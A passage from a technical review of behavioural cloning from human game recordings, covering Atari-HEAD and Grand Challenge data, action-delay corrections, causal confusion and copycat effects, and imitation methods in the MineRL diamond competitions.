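Another way to get better data is to start with better players. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded 117 hours of play in 20 Atari games by four amateurs who knew the games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, which gave players time to think. Holding a key down made the game run at 20 frames a second, a third of the normal speed. Players worked in 15-minute sessions with at least 15 minutes' rest between them, so they were less likely to get tired.

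In Space Invaders, they averaged 3,527 points in 15-minute sessions, more than the best Grand Challenge volunteer ever scored. They averaged 38,715 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best volunteer reached 27,900. Ms. Pac-Man was the only one of the three games where the best volunteer beat their average, with 29,311 points against 28,031.

Kanervisto and colleagues trained clones on 20 Atari-HEAD episodes for each of these three games. In Space Invaders, switching to Atari-HEAD improved the clone about as much as filtering did in Q\*bert, raising it to over 20% of the human score. The 20 episodes contain about 332,000 frames, compared with 4 million in the full Grand Challenge data for that game. The extra data did not make up for whatever made the Atari-HEAD recordings better.

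We can't attribute the gain with Atari-HEAD to player skill alone. Its players scored higher, but there were also only four of them, so the data mixed fewer playing styles. Pausing the game also removed most of the lag between what the players saw and the keys they pressed, which is a separate source of error in the Grand Challenge recordings.

Better players did not produce better clones in the other two games. The best Montezuma's Revenge clone scored 1,812 and learned from the top 5% of the Grand Challenge, where the human average was 4,740. The Atari-HEAD players averaged about eight times the human average in that data, but no clone trained on their play scored higher than 1,812. The best Ms. Pac-Man clone scored 812 and learned from the entire Grand Challenge dataset. Each clone's score is the highest that Kanervisto and colleagues obtained across several dataset sizes and corrections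 for reaction time, so a small difference between datasets may be due to chance.

The Montezuma's Revenge result may be another effect of which situations the recordings cover. A player who scores 38,715 points spends most of the session in rooms that the clone never reaches. The 20 Atari-HEAD episodes include the start of the game at least 20 times, while the top 5% of the Grand Challenge episodes include it at least 92 times. For a clone that struggles to get through the first few rooms, 92 decent attempts at them may help more than 20 excellent ones.

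The training set-up can matter as much as the choice of players. Kanervisto and colleagues list the scores of clones that Zhang and colleagues trained on Atari-HEAD. These clones scored 1,168 in Ms. Pac-Man, well above Kanervisto and colleagues' best, but only 247 in Space Invaders, where Kanervisto and colleagues reached 565 using Atari-HEAD. It would therefore be unwise to rank datasets by comparing scores from different laboratories.

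Recent research on human Atari play often uses Atari-HEAD, while the Grand Challenge recordings seem to have fallen out of use. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) trains on all 20 Atari-HEAD games to study how players use what they see. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) keeps only one player's episodes in three games and leaves out key combinations, to make the demonstrations consistent. Using one player removes the differences between players, but not that player's own lapses. Farama Foundation's *The CrowdPlay Atari Dataset* is a larger, crowdsourced collection with over 300 hours of play. For part of it, the organisers asked participants to follow a specific behaviour, so those recordings include some information about what the player was trying to do.

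*GABRIL* (2025) reports that plain clones trained on Atari-HEAD scored low in early tests, and suggests that the players may have performed suboptimally. The researchers instead recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 games, slowing each game to between 10 and 20 frames a second. They discarded any episode in which the player was distracted or played below their standard. Every Atari demonstration they kept beat the best programs trained by reinforcement learning.

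The suspicion that Atari-HEAD's players played badly is hard to reconcile with the dataset's scores. When Zhang and colleagues let one player per game continue for up to two hours, the scores matched or beat the world record in 8 of the 20 games, although pausing the game made this easier. A clone's low score is therefore weak evidence that the people it learned from played badly.

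## Atari and Doom: late actions and misleading cues

Even a skilled player's recordings can pair an action with the wrong frame, because a key press comes some frames after the event that prompted it. If a Doom player fires 12 frames after an enemy appears, the recording shows the player doing nothing while the enemy is in view, then firing on a frame that may look just like the one before it. If the enemy has stepped behind a wall in the meantime, the recording shows the player firing at an empty corridor.

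This lag, called the action delay, is sometimes harmless. In the running game, a player might decide to jump when the rock is twelve paces away and press the key at ten paces. The clone learns to jump at ten paces, which works just as well. The delay is harmful when it varies, because the key presses then spread over several distances. It is also harmful when the picture changes abruptly, as it does with the enemy in Doom.

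### Pairing actions with earlier frames

Kanervisto and colleagues tested a simple correction. They paired the picture at frame $i$ with the action at frame $i+d$, so a positive $d$ moves every action $d$ frames earlier. They trained clones with shifts from -100 to +100 frames. The table shows the shifts that worked best.

| Recordings | Frames per second | Best shift | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
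| Atari Grand Challenge, top 5% of episodes | 60 | 5 frames (83 ms) | Q\*bert, Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders |
| Atari-HEAD | 60 | 2 frames (33 ms) | Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders |
| Doom | 17.5 | 2 frames (114 ms) | Both scenarios |

The gains were large in the Grand Challenge games and small in Atari-HEAD and Doom. The best Q\*bert clone used the five-frame shift and scored 9,692 points, 41% of the human score. Filtering by score alone had given "over 20%", so the shift may have added almost as much as the filter.

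Shifting the actions did not help in two games. Video Pinball clones did best with no shift. Ms. Pac-Man clones' scores hardly changed except at -100 and +100 frames, where they dropped sharply. Those shifts pair each picture with an action from 1.7 seconds earlier or later. The maze walls may make the exact timing of a key press less important in that game.

Atari-HEAD has a lag even though its game waited for the player. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute the shorter lag to this waiting, which is surely part of the explanation. But the game ran at 20 frames a second while a player held a key down, and at that speed two frames last 100 ms of real time. That is close to the lags of 83 ms and 114 ms in the other recordings, and to the 100 ms correction that the researchers recommend for human data in general.

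The experiment does not show why the shift helps, but two effects probably contribute. Moving the actions back gives the clone more accurate examples, and it also makes the clone act earlier than the players did. A clone that starts to dodge 83 ms sooner has more time to recover from a wrong move.

### One shift for players with different reflexes

Kanervisto and colleagues applied the same shift to everyone in a dataset, which cannot be exactly right for players with different reflexes. If a quick player reacts in 9 frames and a slow one in 15, a shift of 12 frames leaves the slow player's shots three frames late and moves the quick player's shots to three frames before the enemy appears.

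Moving an action too far back is probably worse than not moving it far enough. A shot that is three frames late is still paired with a picture of an enemy, but one that is three frames early is paired with an empty room, from which no clone could learn when to fire. The best single shift for a mixed group should therefore be close to the reaction time of its quickest members. This might be why 83 ms worked best in the Grand Challenge data, although it is very short for a human reaction. Anticipation may also explain this, because a player who sees an obstacle coming can press the key with no lag.

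Kanervisto and colleagues did not report testing a separate shift for each player, which would be easy to try wherever the recordings identify the player. Such shifts would correct for differences in reaction time between players, but not for variation within one player, who reacts faster to an expected enemy than to a surprise.

Shifting the actions by a few frames changes only a minority of labels. If a player alternately holds a key for 30 frames and releases it for 30, a five-frame shift changes 10 labels out of every 60, all of them near the player's decisions to press or release the key. In the remaining frames, the player continues the same action, so the previous action predicts the next one very well.

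### Cues that follow the action

Kanervisto and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with Doom's plasma weapon, which produces a long-lasting blue flash when it fires. Most frames in which the player is firing contain the flash, so a clone can learn to fire in response to the flash, an effect of firing, instead of the enemy that caused the player to fire.

This false rule can predict firing accurately. Suppose a player repeatedly fires for 20 frames and then pauses for 80, and the flash appears in every frame that follows a frame of firing. The rule "fire if there is a flash" is wrong in the first frame of each burst, when there is no flash yet, and in the first frame of each pause, when the flash is still visible. It is right in the other 98 of every 100 frames.

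A clone that always follows this rule never fires, because the flash appears only after it fires. A clone can instead sample its actions with the player's frequencies. The player fires in one of the 80 frames without a flash, so the clone starts firing with a probability of 1.25% per frame. The player fires in 19 of the 20 frames with a flash, so the clone continues with a probability of 95%. Its bursts last 20 frames on average and its pauses last 80, like the player's, but their timing doesn't depend on where the enemies are.

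This example is an illustration, not an experimental result. Because of this risk, Kanervisto and colleagues gave their clones no past frames or actions, and *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) also names causal confusion as a known weakness of the method. Leaving out the past does not remove the flash, though, because the flash is visible in a single frame.

### Drawing the previous action on the screen

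de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tested the problem by adding a misleading cue on purpose. They trained clones of three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, on pairs of consecutive frames. One version of the images was unaltered. The other had a small number in the corner that showed the previous action. The networks and the demonstrations were otherwise the same. They ran similar tests on two simple control tasks without images.

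The clones played worse when their input included the previous action. They either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In Pong, the clone with the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored fewer points in play. The cue must have caused this, since nothing else differed between the clones.

The same pattern can occur without an artificial number. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained clones to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A clone with a record of the car's recent positions predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had an average of 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. Collision counts varied a lot for both clones, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

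To remove the false cue, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could play with any subset of its image features switched off. They then tested different subsets in the game and gave more weight to the features that went with high scores. Thirty features give about a billion subsets, so they estimated each feature's contribution instead of trying them all. In Pong and UpNDown, this matched the performance of a comparable clone trained on images without the number. Unlike plain cloning, the method requires playing the game and observing the score.

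*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes a remedy, OREO, that uses only the recordings. A network first learns to describe each image with codes from a list of 512. Parts that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While the clone trains, OREO repeatedly chooses about half of the codes at random and hides every part of the image with those codes. A clone that relied only on the number in the corner would fail whenever the number was hidden, so it has to learn from the rest of the image too.

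The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen, and averaged eight runs for each game.

| Method | Mean human-normalised score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| Hiding random blocks of image features | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

The mean rose by 32 percentage points but the median by only 7, so a few games account for much of the improvement. The score rose from 241 to 523 in Enduro but fell from 292 to 181 in Asterix. Hiding random blocks, without trying to find objects, produced more than half of the gain in the mean. De Haan and colleagues' method, run without playing the game, had a mean of 71.7%, no better than plain cloning.

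OREO also improved clones in the unaltered games, which the researchers take as evidence that causal confusion occurs there too. Pong provides a good example. A clone trained on ordinary images played badly when the researchers covered the score display, but one trained with the display covered could play whether or not it was visible. However, hiding parts of the input is also a standard way to reduce memorisation of the training data, so reduced causal confusion may not account for the whole gain.

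### Copying the previous action

The copycat problem is causal confusion in which the cue is the clone's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. The driver brakes for many frames, the light turns green, and the driver accelerates for many frames. A program that always repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one where the driver starts to accelerate, but on the road it would never move off. The program can do this without being given the previous action, because two consecutive frames usually reveal it.

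Wen and colleagues trained clones on six simulated robot tasks. The clones received the robot's joint positions at the current and previous step, but not the joint speeds. To measure copying, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. Its error was lower for the clones than for the demonstrators in all six tasks, and about eight times lower for a one-legged hopping robot. The clones were therefore much more repetitive than the demonstrators, and the most repetitive clones tended to earn the least reward. Some clones controlling a running robot never started to move.

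Seeing the past can still help a clone. In five of the six tasks, clones with two steps of input did better than clones with one, because two positions show how fast a joint is moving. The aim is to keep that information without letting the clone copy past actions.

Wen and colleagues did this by training a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the clone's internal summary of what it had seen. The clone's training penalised it whenever the adversary succeeded. The adversary also received the correct next action, so the clone was not penalised for keeping information that the two actions share. On the hopping robot, this made the clone's predictions about ten times worse but raised its reward from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the summary could hold raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the demonstrator's 1,780. The researchers report that the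 improvement was not yet significant when the clone worked from images, as most game clones do.

The demonstrators in all these tests, including the Atari tests of de Haan and colleagues and of the OREO study, were programs trained by reinforcement learning, so the evidence on human recordings is indirect. People hold keys down for many frames, so copying the previous action should predict their actions at least as well as it predicts the programs' actions, and probably better at high frame rates. But the demonstrations came from one program at a time, so they don't show how copying interacts with differences between players.

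### Working out who is playing

In a dataset that pools several players, past actions help identify who is playing. A player's habits affect both the previous action and the next one, so the two are related even if neither causes the other. If the data came from one consistent player and the screen showed everything relevant, the previous action would not help predict the next one.

This information can be very useful. In the running game, the clone that chose left or right afresh at each of five steps got past the rock in 6.25% of attempts. A clone that remembers its first step can choose a side once and keep to it, as each human did, by copying its previous action. It gets past the rock every time.

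Memory also helps when the players differ in skill. In the earlier mixture, weak players supply 80% of the frames and err 30% of the time, while strong players err 2% of the time. A clone without memory got ten steps right in 6.1% of attempts. One that remembers its actions and infers the player perfectly does so in 18.6%, the same as the players' average. Each correct action raises the probability that the clone is imitating a strong player, so it is less likely to err at the next step.

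The same inference works against the clone after a mistake. The probabilities follow from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{0.2 \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{strong})}{0.2 \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{strong}) + 0.8 \times P(\text{actions} \mid \text{weak})}$$

| Actions so far | Probability of a strong player | Chance of an error at the next step |
|---|---|---|
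| None | 20% | 24% |
| Five right | 57% | 14% |
| Five right, then one wrong | 8% | 28% |

When a human player makes one mistake, another is twice as likely, because most mistakes in the recordings come from weak players. A clone may instead make a mistake because it learned imperfectly or reached an unfamiliar screen. It then continues as if a weak player had made the mistake, even though the mistake isn't evidence of anyone's skill.

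A perfectly trained clone can make a related error if the players had information that it lacks. Suppose Doom players remember which of two corridors has a medical kit and always take that one. The clone doesn't have this information, so it picks a corridor at random and goes left when the kit is on the right. In the recordings, players who turned left always found a kit there, so the clone's own turn counts as evidence that the kit is on the left. It keeps walking down the empty corridor because no recording shows a player turning back. Ortega and colleagues discuss this type of error in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), and Swamy and colleagues (2022) study it in imitation learning where part of the context is hidden from the learner.

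A clone may be able to identify the player without any memory. Atari games show the running score, so a high score on the screen indicates that a strong player made the recording. At the start of a game, when the score is low, the clone has no such clue and imitates the whole mixture of players. This could make poor openings more likely, even in a clone that has learned to play well later in the game.

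If these arguments are right, memory should both help and hurt more when clones are trained on pooled data than on one player's data. A direct test would be to train clones with and without memory on one player's recordings and on the same number of frames from many players. None of the experiments described here does this.

### Memory in StarCraft

In the closest test on human recordings, Mathieu and colleagues compared a StarCraft clone without memory to clones with two kinds of memory. Memory should be valuable in StarCraft because players see only the areas near their own units and must remember what they saw elsewhere. A long short-term memory module, or LSTM, carries a running summary from one step to the next, while a transformer can access earlier steps directly. The table shows how often each clone beat one of the game's strongest built-in opponents.

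| Memory | Training steps (observations) | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | not stated separately | 70% |
| None | 10 billion | 84% |
| Transformer | 10 billion | 85% |
| Transformer | 20 billion | 89% |

The LSTM clone had the lower loss but won fewer games, as causal confusion would predict. Mathieu and colleagues did not test for copying, though, and other explanations are possible. One is the number of observations in each training update. A clone without memory won 84% of its games when trained on 32,768 observations at a time, but only 79% when trained on 16,384. If the LSTM clone had to use smaller updates, as is common with this type of memory, that explains part of the gap.

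The comparison also does not cleanly separate clones with memory from those without it. Even the clone "without memory" received most of the details of the previous action. The researchers left out the action's location on the map because including it caused too much overfitting, which may have been a case of copying. Every clone also received the player's MMR, so it did not need memory to estimate the player's skill, although memory could still have helped it recognise a strategy.

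The transformer results show that memory does not always hurt. At 10 billion observations, the difference between 84% and 85% is too small to be meaningful with only one network of each kind. With twice as much training, the transformer improved to 89%, whereas the clone without memory had stopped improving. Longer training may have helped the transformer use the past better.

### Larger models and more data

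Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, argue that causal confusion shrinks as models and datasets grow. They collected over 8,300 hours of play in many 3D games, recorded at 20 frames a second by experienced players who were told to leave out waiting periods. Their clones take past images and actions as input. The researchers found that including past actions made the clones behave more like people, because they learned to hold a key for several frames before switching. With little data, however, the clones also showed pronounced causal confusion.

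They began with a small driving problem. The input shows whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, along with three random numbers. The right policy is to brake only for obstacles. A network with no non-linear layers made no progress towards this policy, although it could in principle represent it. Deeper networks learned it faster than shallow ones. All the networks learned from the same demonstrations, so these differences were due to depth.

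For real games, Yue and colleagues measured how much a clone relies on what it sees. They replaced some of the images in a recording with images from other scenes in the same game, left the past actions as they were, and compared the clone's predictions before and after:

$$\text{score} = \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o, a),\, f(\tilde{o}, a)\big)$$

Here $o$ is the original sequence of images, $\tilde{o}$ is the altered one, $a$ is the sequence of actions, and $f$ gives the clone's predicted probabilities. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A clone that only copies its past actions makes the same predictions for both image sequences, so it scores zero.

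The researchers trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. Scores generally rose with both model size and the amount of data, but on the smallest dataset, of 30 million frames, larger models did not reliably score higher.

The datasets in the earlier studies are much smaller than the one in that exception. At 20 frames a second, 30 million frames is about 417 hours of play, while the original Atari Grand Challenge release has 45 hours, and Kanervisto and colleagues recorded about an hour for each of their Doom scenarios. These results give no reason to expect that a larger network will solve the problem for datasets of that size.

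A high score also does not guarantee that the clone responds to the right part of the image. The Doom flash is in the image, so a clone that fired whenever it saw blue could score well. Confidence affects the score too. Suppose two clones reverse their predictions when the images change, one from 90% to 10% and the other from 60% to 40%. The first scores about 1.76 and the second about 0.08. Larger models trained on more data may be more confident, which could explain part of the rise in score. Yue and colleagues found that the score kept rising after a model had begun to overfit.

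Their tests of actual play somewhat favour larger models, but the trend is uneven. In a simple shooting game, the four models, from smallest to largest, landed 24, 21, 28 and 37 more hits than they received. In a hovercraft race, they took 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds per lap. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The largest model also did best when the researchers compared videos of play in commercial games without knowing which model had produced them.

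All four models in these play tests had learned from the full dataset, so we can't tell how much the additional data improved play. Yue and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data matters as well as its size. Their recordings include different playing styles and mouse settings, but training on a larger share of them adds hours and probably players at the same time. More hours from the same people might make it easier to separate causes from coincidences, while more people would also add conflicting habits and reaction times.

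## MineRL diamond demonstrations: idle frames, rare actions and averaged controls

Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes a dozen steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. The player chops wood, turns it into planks and sticks, and builds a crafting table. The player then uses the table to make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and finally an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Walking and digging take up most of the game, but a clone that misses one brief crafting step can't get any further.

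Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition*, set a task for programs that learn from the MineRL recordings. The program starts each game at a random place in a random world, with an empty inventory. The game ends when the program dies, finds a diamond or reaches 18,000 frames (15 minutes). The program earns points the first time it obtains each item.

| Item | Points | Running total |
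|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 67 |
| Furnace | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The points rise so steeply that a few good games can make up most of an average score. One game that reaches an iron ingot scores about as much as 15 games that stop at a wooden pickaxe combined.

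A plug-in recorded the demonstrations by saving the messages between each player's computer and the MineRL server, so the organisers could replay any game and redraw it with different textures. The dataset records crafting an item as a single action, although the human player had to work through a menu.

### How skilled the players were

Guss and colleagues compared the length of each task's recordings with their benchmark for expert play. Most were within the expert range, and a smaller number of slower ones came from beginners and intermediate players.

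Completion time is a rough measure of skill in this task. Diamonds exist in only a small part of each randomly generated world, so a slow game may reflect bad luck. The benchmark is also an average, so many of the experienced players' own games would be slower. If the comparison included unfinished games, it would wrongly rate a player who died after two minutes as highly skilled.

The organisers also let users filter the recordings by metadata. The example in the competition proposal keeps only episodes shorter than 15,000 frames, or 12.5 minutes. The Atari filter instead favoured long episodes, because good players survived longer. A length limit alone would keep the games of players who died early, so it makes sense to combine it with the final score, which the dataset also records. The proposal has no results comparing clones trained with and without the filter.

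Some evidence suggests that filtering by success helps. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team NoActionWasted kept only successful games for its entry in the 2020 competition and found that this consistently improved performance. The paper gives no figures, and the filter removes unlucky games as well as badly played ones.

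Players' low skill was probably not the main obstacle for clones, though. Guss and colleagues trained their first clones on expert recordings of two simpler tasks. The tree-chopping clone collected 43.9 logs out of a possible 64, compared with 3.8 for random play. The navigation clone, which had to reach a marked place 64 metres away, scored 4.2 out of 100, against 1.0 for random play. Both clones' scores are averages over their best 100 consecutive games, so they overstate usual performance.

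### Idle frames and simplified controls

Anssi Kanervisto, Janne Karttunen and Ville Hautamäki entered the 2019 competition with plain behavioural cloning, as they describe in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*. Their clone scored 17.9 and came fifth in the final round. It received the current frame and the contents of the inventory. The team left out past frames because they had made the clone play worse in experiments.

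The team discarded every frame in which the player took no action. In the running game, this would remove the players' pauses in front of the rock, so the clone would learn to jump immediately. Slow or distracted players produce more idle frames, so this step also removes a difference between players. But it removes deliberate waiting too, such as standing by a furnace until the iron is ready.

The team also ignored the controls for moving left, right or back, sneaking, and sprinting. If a player only stepped sideways in a frame, the team counted it as idle and threw it away. Players who sidestepped a lot lost more of their data than players who turned and walked forward, so the clone learned more from those who turned.

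The clone chose its actions through ten separate heads, so it had the same independent-heads problem as in the rock example. All ten heads could choose "none" at the same moment, and the clone would then press nothing even though every training frame contained an action. The team did not publish a comparison with the idle frames left in, so we don't know how much removing them helped.

### Rare crafting actions

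Crafting from the inventory accounts for 0.07% of the frames in the diamond recordings, and crafting at a nearby table for 0.04%. A single item, such as the wooden pickaxe, appears in about one frame in 10,000, or roughly once every eight minutes of play.

Failing to predict such an action barely affects the loss. If the clone gives it a probability of 0.01 when the player takes it, this adds about 0.0005 to the average loss over 10,000 frames, compared with the clone's average loss of about 1.5. Training therefore does little to teach the clone the one action that allows it to continue.

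However, the clone did learn some rare actions. Kanervisto's team looked at the moments when the clone had the materials it needed. The clone consistently assigned a probability of over 50% to crafting a wooden pickaxe, one of the rarest actions. The probabilities of crafting a table and of placing it on the ground were usually lower, at under 60% in 99% of cases. In the games the team watched, the clone reliably made a crafting table but rarely put it down, even when it needed the table to continue.

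Differences between players may explain part of this. A player standing at a table with enough wood has little reason to delay making a pickaxe, but a player carrying a table can place it immediately or later, and players may differ in which they prefer. Table placement would then occur in many different situations, with few examples of each. The team did not test this explanation.

When hard-coded rules took over crafting, the scores of three clones rose by 30%, 37% and 92%. The clones' failure to craft comes mainly from the rarity of crafting actions rather than from differences between players, since everyone who gets far in the game has to craft the same basic items. The three clones learned from the same data with the same code, so the difference between a 30% gain and a 92% gain comes from training or from luck in the test games. The clone with the largest gain reached 291 points in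 three of its 200 games, which added 4.4 points to its average.

Giving rare actions more weight in the loss did not help, and neither did discarding frames that contained only common actions. Splitting the task into stages seems to work better. If a stage lasts 30 seconds and ends with one crafting action, that action makes up one frame in 600 instead of one in 10,000. The team that came second in 2019 trained a separate policy for each part of the task and, like Kanervisto's team, learned only from the recordings. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that this team scored 42.4, more than twice the single clone's score. The two entries differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that much of the single clone's weakness came from the method, not the players.

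### Scores that depend on when training stops

Kanervisto's team trained their final system six times and tested it throughout training, with 200 games per test. Stopping training at a different point could raise the average score from 9.5 to 13.1, or 38%. The difference was statistically significant, but the team seem to have chosen the two points after seeing the results, which makes a large gap by chance more likely. Scores on the competition's server were higher, for unknown reasons, so these figures are not comparable to the official 17.9.

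The recordings were the same at both moments, so the problem is unstable training, but differences between players could make it worse. The standard data loader read consecutive frames from each game, so each update used many frames from the same few games. Since each game comes from one person, the clone may have shifted towards imitating a few players at a time, and its behaviour would then depend on whose games it was trained on last.

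To mix the games more evenly, the team stored 500,000 frames in memory and drew the frames for each update at random. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.028, compared with 0.114 for a store of 10,000 frames. They suggest uneven sampling as one explanation for the unstable scores. However, the system whose score moved between 9.5 and 13.1 already used the larger store, so there must be other causes.

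Small engineering choices had effects of a similar size. The team added random noise and changed the brightness and contrast of the training images, a common way to make a network less sensitive to details. Their first settings left everything visible to a human viewer, but the clone trained with them scored 6.0, well below the clones trained with almost invisible changes. A comparison of two ways to filter players could easily show a difference this large by chance, unless the researchers repeated each training run several times.

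### Hidden actions in the 2020 competition

All of the top nine teams in 2019 simplified the controls in some way. The organisers wanted general learning methods rather than methods that relied on knowledge of Minecraft, so they banned hand-chosen actions the following year. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes the new rules, which also added a track for programs that learned only from the recordings.

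To enforce the ban, the organisers replaced each action with a list of 64 numbers between -1 and 1. They trained one network, $g$, to turn actions into these vectors and another, $f$, to turn them back, so that

$$f(g(x)) \approx x$$

for every action $x$. They also trained $f$ to turn any vector in the permitted range into a valid action. They hid the contents of the inventory in the same way, but left the picture unchanged. Participants saw only the vectors, and the organisers changed the two networks between rounds.

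Hiding the actions behind a code makes mode averaging less predictable. Suppose the code is a single number, where values below -0.3 mean "turn left", values above 0.3 mean "turn right" and values in between mean "place a torch". Half the players turn left at a tree, coded as -0.8, and half turn right, coded as 0.8. A clone trained with squared error outputs the average, 0, and places a torch. If the numbers were ordinary steering angles, the same clone would walk straight into the tree, which is also wrong but still related to what the players did.

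Averaging may be why NoActionWasted had no success when it trained a clone directly on the vectors. The team then grouped the human actions into 150 clusters and trained the clone to predict a cluster, a change the team found crucial for good initial behaviour.

### Clustering the human actions

The usual tool was k-means clustering, which places a fixed number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each action vector to its nearest centre. The example code on the *K-means exploration* page of the MineRL competition's documentation finds 30 centres for 100,000 actions from the tree-chopping recordings. A clone then chooses among the 30 centres, much as an Atari clone chooses among joystick actions. If left and right turns have separate clusters, the clone never chooses the point between them.

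Averaging can still happen inside a cluster, because each centre is the average of its members. If a cluster contains two different actions, its centre may be a third action that matches neither.

Rare actions may also fail to get a cluster of their own. Suppose 100,000 frames contain 10 crafting actions, each at a distance of 1 from the nearest centre. They add $10 \times 1^2 = 10$ to the total squared distance. If 20,000 attack actions each lie 0.1 from their centre, they add $20{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 200$. Splitting the attack cluster reduces the total more than giving crafting its own centre if the split removes more than 5% of those 200. NoActionWasted found that some rare but important actions disappeared in this way when it used fewer clusters. In *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis*, a post on the competition's forum, 2020 participant karolisram (2021) reported a similar fault in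 which some agents had no action for looking up.

To find the missing actions, another team, MajiManji, listed those that are rare overall but occur in most episodes. Its program occasionally chose one of these at random. This method separates an action that nearly every player needs once, such as crafting a table, from one that is rare because only a few players use it. The team scored 2.49 in the final round, so the idea did not make up for the weaknesses in the rest of its system.

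The organisers provided four baseline programs, all using clustered actions. The two that learned from the demonstrations scored 2.94 and 2.39, while the two that relied on rewards scored 0.42 and 0.11, although their clusters also came from human play. The best baseline averaged fewer points than a player earns by getting one log and turning it into planks.

None of the four was a plain clone. AIcrowd, the competition platform, later published one for the 2021 contest, which used the same hidden actions. The *Behavioural cloning baseline for the Research track* groups the actions into 100 clusters, trains a network to predict the nearest cluster from the picture, and draws an action at random from the predicted probabilities. Training takes 10 to 15 minutes, and the page gives no score.

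A 2020 entry by michal_opanowicz took this approach further, using 120 clusters and a clone with an LSTM memory module. It won the track for programs that learned only from recordings, scoring 13.3, compared with 17.9 for Kanervisto's clone the year before. Its success with memory suggests that leaving out the past is not essential in Minecraft.

Hiding the actions probably lowered scores in general. The top nine teams' average first-round score fell from 31.8 in 2019 to 8.1 in 2020. *JueWu-MC* (2021) attributes the drop to harder rules that stopped participants from using tricks with the controls. But its entry, which combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning, scored 77.0 under these rules in 2021, above the winning score of 61.6 in 2019. Clustered human actions were therefore not what limited most entries.

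### Phasing out the human data

The 2019 winner started by training on the recordings, then gradually stopped using them. Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) developed this method further as ForgER in *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*. The program also has to play the game and collect rewards, so the method isn't pure behavioural cloning.

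ForgER first divides the task into subtasks by the order in which items appear in a player's inventory, such as six logs, then 24 planks, then a crafting table. The sequence can come from a single recorded game, in which case the program follows one player's plan instead of mixing several. Each subtask has its own network and includes only the crafting actions it needs.

Each network starts by learning from the human recordings with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, the method that Kurin and colleagues used for Atari. It then plays the game and trains on a mixture of human data and its own experience. After $k$ episodes, the share of human data is

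$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the episode at which it stops using human data. With $d = 50$, half of the training data is human after 25 episodes and none after 50. From then on, the players' mistakes and disagreements can affect the program only through what it has already learned.

Skrynnik and colleagues tested this part of the method in the tree-chopping task. ForgER collected 62 logs, compared with 49 for ordinary deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which keeps using the human data. They then varied how accurately the program's actions matched the players' controls. Phasing out the human data worked better than keeping it with a crude set of seven actions, but made hardly any difference with a more accurate set of ten. The recordings came from the same players, so much of the benefit seems to come from correcting badly converted actions rather than from discarding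 weak play.

The researchers tested how the quality of demonstrations affects learning in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. They sorted demonstrations from one trained program into high-, medium- and low-scoring groups. With the low-scoring group, the learner did better the sooner it stopped using the demonstrations. With the high-scoring group, stopping too early made it do worse. Ordinary deep Q-learning from demonstrations did better with the medium group than with the high-scoring one, which the researchers attribute to the wider range of situations in the medium group. Because every demonstration came from the same program, the experiment compares good and bad episodes but not different players.

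Phasing out demonstrations was also not always the best way to handle poor ones. In three simple control tasks, Skrynnik and colleagues compared ForgER to POfD, another method for learning from imperfect demonstrations. The two performed about equally with high-scoring demonstrations, but POfD did better with low-scoring ones. ForgER did better in two other tasks, where good demonstrations had become inaccurate when converted to a smaller set of actions.

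For the diamond task, the researchers retrained the winning 2019 program without the competition's limits on training and compared it to two versions of ForgER over 1,000 games each. ForgER++ uses subtasks that they adjusted by hand.

| Games that reached | 2019 winner | ForgER | ForgER++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 716 | 744 | 790 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 713 | 744 | 789 |
| Iron pickaxe | 12 | 43 | 83 |
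| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average score** | 57.7 | 74.1 | 104.3 |

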